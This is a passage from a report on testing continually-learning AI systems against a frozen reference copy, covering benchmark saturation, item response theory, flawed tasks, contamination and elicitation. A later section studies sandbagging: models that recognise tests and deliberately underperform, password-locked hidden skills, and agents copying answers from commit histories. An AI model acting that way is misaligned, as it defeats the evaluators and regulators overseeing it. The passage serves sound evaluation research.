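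A tester who relied on the blended index would have seen almost no change, while the success rate on recent software flaws rose sevenfold. The two coding benchmarks also gave different results, so each group needs more than one benchmark. These are company figures, and OpenAI reported each model's best score at any effort setting, which a proper delta test would not allow. Independent figures show the same unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down an index of many benchmarks kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Astra led overall with 166 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167.

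### Ceilings and floors

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch. According to QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September 2026. The two scores come from different versions of the benchmark, because Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7 in June 2026. These 19 changes can explain less than half of the rise.

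Astra's score of 97.6% on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* makes the benchmark useless for measuring a further gain. It has 43 problems, 2 public and 41 private, so the score corresponds to 40 solved out of 41. If Astra were the certified model, an adapted version could solve at most one more problem, a gain of 2.4 points, so it could never exceed a margin of 5 points, however much it learned. ExploitBench has the same ceiling effect, since Astra's score of 100% gives only a lower bound on its lead over Sol.

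At launch, the benchmark had a floor effect. Its private set had 48 problems, so a score of 5% meant two or three solved. A system could have gone from not knowing how to start most of the remaining problems to being one step short of solving them, and its score would not have changed. This is dangerous for a regulator because growth stays invisible for a while and then appears all at once.

Epoch calls Tier 4 saturated because every problem has now been solved by some model in at least one attempt. A particular certified model may still fail half of them, so a tester learns little about it from Epoch's label and needs the reference copy's own score.

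### Replacing a saturated set

When scores on a benchmark are too close to the maximum to show further gains, the tester runs both the adapted system and the stored reference copy on a harder one. The copy's score on the new benchmark becomes the baseline. After correcting FrontierMath, Epoch similarly re-ran a selection of notable older models and found that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

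Rerunning the copy shows where the new scale starts, but not whether a point on it means as much as a point on the old one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined seven systems that the evaluator METR had measured with two versions of its time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Costa fitted a line on a logarithmic scale:

new score = α + β × old score

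If β is 1, the new version has only shifted the starting point. Here β was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so one doubling on the old version corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. Keeping the same margin would therefore make the test unintentionally stricter.

One reference copy gives one point, and fitting a line takes at least two. The tester can add points by storing earlier releases or by using models with published weights, which anyone can keep unchanged. Estimating the slope precisely takes many more. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take 23 to 31 systems in common, if the noise and the spread of scores stayed the same.

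### Item response theory

Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers, puts this reasoning into mathematical form. It gives every system an ability *θ*, and every task (an "item") a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which sets how sharply the task separates strong systems from weak ones. In a common version,

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

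If ability equals difficulty, the system succeeds half the time. The next table shows the calculated effect of raising a system's ability by 1 when every task has *a* = 1.

| Tasks, relative to the reference copy | Reference copy | Adapted system | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (*b* is 3 below its ability) | 95% | 98% | 3 points |
| Matched (*b* equals its ability) | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Hard (*b* is 3 above its ability) | 5% | 12% | 7 points |

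The same growth would stay within a margin of 5 points on the easy tasks and exceed it on the others. In this model, a rise of 1 adds more than 20 points whenever the frozen copy scores between 20% and 50%, so that is a good range to aim for. The tasks should still differ in difficulty. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) found that the items in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two older language benchmarks, were too similar to distinguish well between models, while the more varied ARC Challenge did much better.

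The formula also lets a tester convert a margin on one benchmark into the equivalent margin on another. Suppose the copy scores 88% on an old set and the adapted system scores 93%. If all tasks within a set are equally hard, the same rise in ability would take the adapted system to about 44% on a new set where the copy scores 30%. A 5-point margin near the top of the old set's scoring range therefore corresponds to about 14 points on the new set.

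This works only if both sets share one ability scale. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so two sets fitted separately will have different zeros and, for a similar reason, different units. Something common to both sets has to link them, and *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses the models themselves. Every model answers every item, which makes the models "common persons". This is rarely possible in human exams. A reference copy is an unusually good common person because taking the exam doesn't change its abilities.

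Exam boards more often link exams through shared questions. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that these questions need to stay stable only as a group, so a few that drift do limited harm. But a system that learns in use might see all of them at once, for example if someone published the old test. It is therefore safer to link tests through unchanged systems than through unchanged questions.

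Item response theory needs far more data than a delta does. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* drew on up to 192 models, and Costa warns that small or clustered samples of models can make the estimates unstable. Testing dozens of models on a secret set of dangerous tasks would also expose those tasks dozens of times. Many benchmarks publish only averages, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) works from those, but with its method, splitting one benchmark into two doubles its weight. For most testers, item response theory will be useful for choosing tasks and converting margins, while the breach decision will rest on a direct comparison with the reference copy.

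### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known coding benchmarks, turned out to have many broken tasks. It has 500 tasks, each taken from a real repair to open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. The most common flaw was a test that required implementation details missing from the task description. For example, one task required a function named `get_annotation`, which its description never mentioned. Other tests checked features that the description left out.

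The number of flawed tasks works out to 82, or about 16% of the whole set, so a capable system without inside knowledge might stall near 84%. When OpenAI published the audit, the best scores had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which left much less room for improvement than it seemed.

A tester who rushes to replace a saturated benchmark may end up with a worse one. OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, and some trackers were moving to it too. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives the performance ceiling of older benchmarks as a reason for the move. OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken and withdrew its advice. Investigator agents, whose findings a researcher reviewed, counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers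 counted 249.

FrontierMath had a similar problem, though expert mathematicians wrote it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By the end of human checking, Epoch had corrected or removed 42%.

Comparison with a reference copy protects against some of these faults. If a task is impossible, both systems fail it and the error cancels when their scores are subtracted, but including such tasks still makes the test less sensitive. Suppose 60 of 200 tasks are impossible and the adapted system solves 9 more of the other 140 than the copy does. Its gain is 6.4 points on the sound tasks but only 4.5 on the full set, where it would go undetected with a 5-point margin.

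An error does not cancel when it affects the two systems differently, which can happen in several ways:

- **Tests that are too strict** reward a system that has picked up the hidden detail. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks it considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model recalled the release in which a parameter called `edit_only` had appeared in Django, a web framework. An assistant that had spent months on Django projects could learn many such facts and gain points without programming any better.
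- **Tests that are too loose** let incomplete repairs through. Engineers found this in 9.4% of SWE-bench Pro. A system that had learned to hand in quick, partial work would appear to have improved.
- **Wrong problem statements or answer keys** can penalise the better system. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a public problem with an error in its wording, where several models had correctly answered the question as printed, though not the one its author had in mind.

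The most useful tasks to audit are those that one system passes and the other fails, whichever system passed, with the auditor unaware of which it was. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that models tended to fail, so it was well suited to finding tests that were too strict but not tests that were too loose. Item response theory can also help. If strong models fail an item more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that uses this pattern to find likely labelling errors and ambiguous items.

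After a benchmark is corrected, the tester has to update the scores of both the adapted model and the reference copy. In January 2026 Epoch regraded the old answers to one Tier 4 problem because the grader had been wrong. Another problem had an error in its statement, so Epoch reran it on every model that had scored above 10%.

### A system that learns the test

In its February audit, OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. The tasks come from public code that many companies use for training. For reference testing, when this contamination happens matters more than how much of it there is. If the certified model saw the answers before approval, both the reference copy and the adapted system start with them. Both scores are then closer to the ceiling, but the difference between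 them stays roughly right. If the system sees the answers after approval, only the adapted system benefits, and the whole effect shows up as a capability gain.

A model that learns continually can get benchmark answers in several ways. A user may paste a public benchmark task into a chat that later becomes training data. An agent may save a solution as a skill and load it months later when the same task appears in the test. The answer may also be available during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. An agent that had learned through use to check the commit history first would beat its reference copy without being a better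 programmer.

A tester can estimate the effect by splitting the tasks into those the system could have met and those it could not:

contamination ≈ delta on exposed tasks − delta on unexposed tasks

Suppose the adapted model beats the reference copy by 18 points on public tasks and by 6 on private ones. This suggests that about 12 points of the public gain came from exposure to the public tasks. The two sets need not be equally hard, but the reference copy should score about the same on both, because otherwise ceiling and floor effects would distort the comparison.

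Epoch runs a simpler version of this check. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch holds back the other 20. In Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't, which works out to 7 of 28 and 11 of 20. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, though the difference was not statistically significant. On the easier tiers, OpenAI has every problem but lacks some of the solutions. There the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the rest, again not a significant difference. The check found no sign of a leak, but with so few problems it could have detected only a large one.

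Fresh tasks avoid the question of whether a model has already seen them. OpenAI worried that Astra's exposure to old software flaws had affected its ExploitBench score, so it built a new set of tasks from flaws of the previous three months. On the new set, Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5% and Astra's from 100% to 39.0%. Exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the new flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol grew from 21.5 to 33.5 percentage points.

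New test tasks soon stop being new to a system that learns in use. Descriptions and patches of a new flaw spread online, and a system with web access or frequent retraining may absorb them within weeks, while the reference copy has only the information it had at approval. Some of the resulting gain is real, because an agent with up-to-date information about software is more useful to someone attacking current software. The delta ought to include that gain, but not any gain from memorising a solution to the exact test task.

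### Secret tests and outside checks

Keeping tasks private is the most common protection. Epoch has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems and keeps the rest private, and AILuminate mixes public and private prompts. Tasks become less private once the tester sends them to a model on someone else's servers, where they may be logged. Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek through another provider, Fireworks, for data security. In reference testing, the company that trains the adapted system often hosts it too, so the tester should run both systems on independent machines, or at least assume that the company has seen the tasks.

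A tester can go further by using each task in only one round of testing, so that a later leak does no harm. This also avoids most of the statistical problems caused by reusing one set. The new tasks will never be exactly as hard as the old ones, but the tester can account for the difference by running the reference copy on them too. The remaining problem is the work of writing new tasks. QbitAI reports that each Tier 4 problem came out of a short research project that took its author several weeks, so retiring 41 of them after every test would be impractical. A tester could instead replace a fraction of the tasks each time and write single-use tasks mainly for the dangerous-capability group, where a false result would do the most harm.

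The serious objection to secret tests is that outsiders cannot check them. A company could lose its approval over tasks that nobody else has seen, and a lenient regulator could pass a system on tasks that are too easy. FrontierMath's record supports the objection. Epoch launched the benchmark in November 2024, but the extent of its errors did not come out until 2026. By QbitAI's account, OpenAI noticed them first, and it was the only company with access to most of the problems. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks, by contrast, were open to anyone. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes how one person audited the full set and judged 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Openness did not get them repaired, though, as the auditor raised the matter with the maintainers and heard nothing back.

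For some skills, a tester can keep answers from leaking and still let outsiders check the results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes 68 unsolved mathematical problems written in Lean, a language in which a program can verify a proof. There is no answer key to leak, and anyone can check a claimed solution. The weak point is the translation into Lean, since AI produced 18 of the 68 statements and Epoch acknowledges that errors may remain. QbitAI reports that Astra has solved 2 of the 68, so scores on the set are close to zero for now. Testers can similarly verify a working exploit by running it against the vulnerable program in isolation.

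Advice on growing a pathogen cannot be checked automatically like this, and publishing the retired questions could help an attacker. The tester can instead deposit a hash of the tasks and answer keys before the test, so that any later change can be detected. A second evaluator with security clearance can review the tasks and rerun a sample on both systems. The public would still have to trust the two evaluators, but the company under test would have a way to contest a faulty task.

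## Capability that tests fail to bring out

Even a clean, secret set of tasks measures only what a model did during the test. A model that fails to write a working exploit may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time. Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. Testers who skip it may significantly underestimate a model, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

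The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do and what a given test brought out. Write *K* for the score a system would get with the best elicitation, *S* for the score it got, and *G* = *K* − *S* for the gap. For an adapted system *A* and a reference copy *R*:

*S*(*A*) − *S*(*R*) = [*K*(*A*) − *K*(*R*)] − [*G*(*A*) − *G*(*R*)]

A model's gap is the score it could reach minus the score it gets. The measured gain is the true gain minus the amount by which the adapted model's gap exceeds the reference copy's. In three invented cases, the same reference copy scores 30 but could score 45, a gap of 15.

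| Case | Adapted system, measured | Adapted system, true | Its gap (reference copy's gap is 15) | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gaps | 40 | 55 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Adapted system better elicited | 42 | 47 | 5 | 12 | 2 |
| Adapted system worse elicited | 31 | 60 | 29 | 1 | 15 |

If a test fails to bring out the same amount of capability in the adapted model and the frozen reference copy, the gaps cancel, so even a mediocre test can give the right gain. If the gap is larger for the reference copy, the measured gain is too high, and a company with a margin of 5 points could be found in breach for a true gain of 2. If the gap is larger for the adapted model, the measured gain is too low, and a system that had gained 15 points could pass easily.

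Each score is a lower bound on what its system can do, but the difference between two scores is not a bound on the true gain. To bound the gain, the tester needs a limit on how far each score falls below what its system can do. If there is good reason to think that neither shortfall exceeds 8 points, the true gain lies within 8 points of the measured one, so a measured gain of 3 could be anything from a loss of 5 to a gain of 11.

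The "best" elicitation also needs a limit, because random typing would eventually pass a test given endless attempts. A sensible limit is what the people the regulator worries about could do with their skills and resources. AISI uses elicitation experiments this way, to represent malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

### How much elicitation can add

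An early attempt to put a size on the gap converted improvements into training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed techniques of five kinds: teaching a model to use tools, better prompts, scaffolds, choosing among several candidate solutions, and generating better data for fine-tuning. For each, they asked how much more compute the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement:

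compute-equivalent gain = compute needed to match the enhanced model without the technique ÷ compute actually used in training

Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Most of the techniques assessed this way were worth more than a fivefold increase, and fine-tuning for them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

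These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They noted that such techniques often help in only one domain, whereas more training compute helps more generally. They also noted that asking a model to reason step by step typically helps larger models more, and that some techniques work only above a certain size. This may matter more than the averages for a comparison of two systems, because the same technique can narrow one system's gap without changing the other's.

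METR (2024) tested GPT-4 on 195 tasks in areas such as coding, system administration and question answering. With a simple scaffold, the pretrained model solved 5% of the tasks, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, solved 30%. Without changing the model itself, METR then gave the June version more tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

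METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to dramatically raise the capability of a competently tuned model. This helps reference testing, since both systems will usually have had such tuning. But the 8-point difference in METR's experiment, if real, would exceed a margin of 5. Two ready-made scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a tester can easily create a gap by accident.

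### When more compute helps one system more

METR's 2024 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, but recent models keep improving with far more. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the AI security company Irregular, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger limits than older ones did.

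McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the work beyond cybersecurity. They tested three successive releases each of Anthropic's Claude Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all with the same scaffold and token limits. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. Models could submit many answers per attempt, and on most benchmarks a task counted as solved if any answer was correct. The gains below are averages, in percentage points.

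| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| TerminalBench (work on a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
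| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two kinds of gain overlap, because later answers use up tokens. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely (11.7 ± 11.0). The two oldest models levelled off early on that benchmark, while the later ones generally kept improving, so the measured gap between old and new releases depended on where the tester stopped. Newer releases mostly did better by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently.

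A simple formula shows what this does to a capability delta. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released over eighteen months and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the compute allowed, with no plateau in sight. On such a line, each doubling of the token limit adds the same number of points, *b*. If the reference copy and the adapted system have different slopes,

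delta at the larger limit = delta at the smaller limit + (*b* of the adapted system − *b* of the reference copy) × number of doublings

Suppose the reference copy gains 2 points per doubling of tokens, the adapted system gains 5, and the delta at 2 million tokens is 3 points. The delta grows by 3 points per doubling, so at 64 million tokens, five doublings later, it is 3 + 3 × 5 = 18 points, though the test at 2 million would have found no breach.

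AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the same effect in time horizons for cyber tasks. Here a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes 80% of the time rather than half. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate at the current frontier from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

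The pattern isn't universal, as AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. All these comparisons also show only that gaps can differ between one release and the next. An assistant that has changed through months of use may differ from its certified version by much less, or in another direction. Adapting to everyday work could even shrink its gap by teaching it habits, such as checking its own output, that a tester would otherwise need a good prompt to bring out.

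### Equal effort for both systems

The remedy is to try equally hard with each system. For the common methods, that means the following.

| Method | What the tester does | What equal effort requires |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Rewrites the instructions or adds worked examples | The same number of drafts for each system, each keeping its own best |
| Best of many attempts | Lets the system try repeatedly and selects an answer | The same number of tries and the same way of selecting |
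| Better tools | Adds a debugger, a browser or a stronger scaffold | The same tools, and equal time spent getting each system to use them well |
| More test-time compute | Raises the token limit | The same range of limits |
| Fine-tuning on the task | Briefly trains a copy on examples | The same examples and amount of training, on copies that the tester then discards |

Putting equal effort into both systems may require different prompts. An assistant that has spent a year with one company's instructions may respond well to that company's phrasing and poorly to a generic prompt, and a prompt tuned on the adapted system may work poorly on the reference copy. The conditions *C* in the capability delta should therefore fix the procedure (how many drafts, how many hours, which tools) and let the resulting prompt differ. The tester should tune prompts on practice tasks, since tuning them on the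 test tasks would inflate the score. Under AISI's protocol, testers should use a suitable baseline, run a pilot study and take precautions against leaked data. AISI's researchers report both failed and successful techniques, which in a reference test would let a company see how hard the tester had tried with each system.

Testing two models with equal effort can still leave more of one model's capability undetected. METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then largely transferred them to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which it acknowledged may have exaggerated the difference between the two. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder tasks, contrary to its prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. A reference copy and its descendant probably respond to added effort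 more similarly than models from different companies do, but the tester should check by raising the effort in steps. If the copy's score has levelled off while the adapted system's is still climbing, the measured delta is too small. If both are still climbing, the true delta is not yet known.

### Skills hidden on purpose

Testers can rarely tell how well elicitation works, because they don't know the model's true capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding skills themselves. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In one case, a coding model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with about a billion. They then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password and compared the result with the model's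 score when given the password.

When the task called for a long answer, such as a program, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked others too, even when the researchers had locked each subject with a different password. Fine-tuning on poor demonstrations did not recover all of the hidden performance, however many the researchers used.

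Reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations and a reward for each correct answer, recovered most of the skill if the locked model sometimes succeeded by itself. It did much worse in mathematics when the model started out weak, because the model seldom produced a correct solution to reinforce.

These locks were artificial, and a skill that a model has never had reason to use may be harder to bring out than one hidden behind a simple password. In a small experiment, models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards. The method is also weakest for skills that exceed human ability, where it matters most, because nobody can write good demonstrations of them.

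The experiment suggests a useful check for reference testing, in which the tester briefly fine-tunes a copy of each system on the same few examples. If the reference copy's score rises from 30 to 44 after training on ten examples, those examples probably did not teach it the skill. Much heavier training would be weaker evidence, because it could have taught the skill from scratch.

### Does surfacing a skill count as growth?

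If a company retrains a certified model on user feedback, and the adapted system now reliably does a task that the certified model managed once in fifty tries, has the system become more capable?

One view is that bringing out a hidden capability does not count as a capability gain. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it can be brought out by a reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is reasonable, while pasting in a French dictionary is not. By that definition, the certified model already had the skill that later surfaced, and anyone determined enough could have used it. The approval therefore covered that skill along with the rest of the model. A rule that counted surfacing as growth would punish a company for making its product reliable, and a regulator could put a compliant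 system in breach merely by finding a better prompt for it.

The argument for counting higher reliability as a new capability starts from what people can do with the system. If the steps are independent, a 20-step task succeeds about 12% of the time when each step succeeds 90% of the time, and about 82% of the time when each step succeeds 99% of the time. The certified model could already do every step, but for practical purposes the adapted system has a new ability. If the model usually failed at the task when evaluators approved it, nobody weighed the risk of a model that usually succeeds.

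Reliability matters less when the user can recognise a success. An attacker can run a hundred candidate software exploits and keep the one that works, so an ability that shows up once in fifty tries is already dangerous. But a person following advice on growing a pathogen can't easily test a hundred versions. McFadyen and colleagues measured a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got feedback on whether each was right and 9.3 points when it didn't.

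A tester can partly separate the two kinds of gain. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, draw the line at what a model can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts and search. Training that makes such behaviour more frequent is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They show why the first can look dramatic. When reward training keeps a model close to its original version, then in the simplest case of success or failure it multiplies the odds of success:

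new odds = old odds × e^(*r*/β)

Here *r* is the extra reward for success, and β sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to its old behaviour. If *r*/β is 3.5, a success rate of 2% becomes 40%, but a rate of zero stays at zero however large the reward is.

Two adapted systems can both succeed at a task 40% of the time even though one descends from a certified model that could occasionally do the task and the other from one that never could. Running many attempts on each certified model exposes the difference, because a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

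| Certified model's success rate | Delta with 1 attempt | Delta with 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 38 points | 13 points |
| 0% | 40 points | 100 points |

With one attempt, the two gains look alike. With a hundred attempts, the second gain reaches the maximum, while the first shrinks because the certified model succeeds at least once 87% of the time. No number of attempts can prove that a rate is exactly zero, so the tester has to fix the number of attempts in advance. On multiple-choice questions, any model would look capable if it had a hundred guesses.

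Researchers disagree about whether training on rewards usually gives a model new capabilities or makes it better at using those it already has. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a 2025 survey, describes analyses in which the original model catches up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. It also notes that about a third of the works it covers report higher success for the trained model even with many attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on solvable sub-tasks builds chains of reasoning that the original model lacked.

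Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests reconciling them by looking at what the model could do before training. If it sometimes solves the whole task, training mostly amplifies that ability. If it can do every part but never combines them, training may produce a new combination. If it lacks a part, it must first acquire it. In tests with three small models on artificial tasks, Qu found that mastering every part did not guarantee progress. Reward training could fail completely when the model never found a full solution, while a modest amount of teaching on combinations made large gains possible.

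Regulators should worry about the middle case. A certified model might be able to find a flaw, write an exploit and move through a network when asked to do each separately, yet never carry out a whole attack. If an adapted system had learned to combine these steps, testing them separately would show no gain. The dangerous-capability group therefore needs to include whole tasks as well as individual steps.

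The approval record offers a reasonable way to decide whether surfacing a skill counts as capability growth. If evaluators brought the skill out at approval and accepted the risk, making it more dependable is closer to routine adaptation, provided they also considered what dependable use would mean. If they missed the skill, or dismissed it as too unreliable to matter, its surfacing counts as growth relative to what was approved. To apply this, a tester needs to compare the adapted model with the reference copy twice, once under ordinary conditions of use and once with full elicitation. A large gain in ordinary use with almost none under full elicitation suggests that adaptation surfaced a skill the reference copy already had.

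### Trying new methods on the old copy

A stored score gets out of date for yet another reason, which is that testers learn. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Since the reference copy never changes, testing it again with current methods shows how much the original evaluation missed. An example, as arithmetic:

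- Reference copy, methods used at approval: 30
- Reference copy, current methods: 41
- Adapted system, current methods: 44

Adaptation accounts for only 3 of the 14 points the adapted system seems to have gained over the old score. The other 11 come from better testing. The 3-point gain is within the 5-point margin, so there is no breach.

The result is still bad news because the approval was based on a score of 30, and the model can score 41. Anyone who knows the new methods can get that score from the certified version, and returning the deployed system to that version would remove only 3 points. The tester should tell the regulator, who can reconsider the approval without accusing the company of letting its system become more capable. Like the 30, the 41 is a lower bound, and next year's methods may produce a higher score.

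To make this comparison, the tester has to know what the original evaluators did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it is really a claim about a testing configuration. A Future of Life Institute comparison of eight developers lists the EU Code's duty to minimise under-elicitation. Three of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) described their elicitation for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and the other five are marked "Not Mentioned". An approval file should therefore hold the prompts, token limits, number of attempts and hours of work alongside the reference copy. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a new method is better or just used more attempts and time.

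### Models that do less in a test

The gap can also come from the model rather than the tester. A model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently than it does with users. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's real ability. Greenblatt and colleagues worry about sandbagging both by models with aims of their own and by companies that want their models to look harmless to an auditor. Underperformance need not be deliberate, however. They cite an earlier finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

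If both systems hold back equally on a test, the effect cancels out in the comparison, like any other equal gap between measured and true capability. But a system that learns from use may learn to recognize evaluations, as in the Oxford piece's thought experiment about CodeBot, and hold back more, while the reference copy stays as it was at approval. The adapted system's gap then widens, and the measured gain falls below the true one. The measured gain can even be negative, which makes the system look safer when it has only become better at recognizing tests.

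More attempts and more tokens help little when a system is holding back, since it can do so every time. Brief fine-tuning on good demonstrations is a stronger check because it trains the system to perform instead of only asking it to. But Greenblatt and colleagues did not simulate developers who try to defeat an auditor, so their success rates are weak evidence about that case.

Records of ordinary use provide a separate check. If the adapted system completes work for its users that it fails at under test, the test has missed a capability. Testers should also investigate any unexplained drop in scores on dangerous tasks, when scores on everyday tasks hold steady, before treating it as a pass. The drop may reflect a harmless loss of skill or a new habit of refusing. To tell which, testers can give the adapted system and the reference copy the same demonstrations and see whether the adapted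 system's scores recover.

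## Telling a real gain from measurement noise

Two systems tested with equal effort can still get different scores by luck. In the earlier 200-task example, the capability delta was 10 points and the margin was 5. Before calling that a breach, the tester needs to know how much the delta would vary across repeats of the whole test with neither system changed.

### What makes scores vary

A benchmark includes only some of the possible tasks, and a different selection would give a different score. METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at the 50% success level without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons moved by only 5 to 10%. The model could have seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic said it did not train on them, and simple checks found no sign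 of memorisation. The model may instead be unusually good at the five public AI research problems that account for most of the difference. METR considers the choice of tasks the main source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in either direction.

The model's randomness adds to this. In the Gomoku experiment by Ban and colleagues, two runs of the same system often chose different moves. Scores vary less than moves, because two different moves can both be good. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers a simple case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across tasks. With one attempt per task, the model's randomness contributes twice as much variance to the score as the choice of tasks does.

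A model's replies to the same prompt usually vary even at temperature zero, where it always takes its most likely token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines sent one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

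Replies to the same prompt can differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. The order depends on how many requests the server handles together, and so on how busy it is with other users. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a separate speed test, work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the order fixed. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 conference paper, the number and type of processors also matter, and the effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a tiny early difference can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

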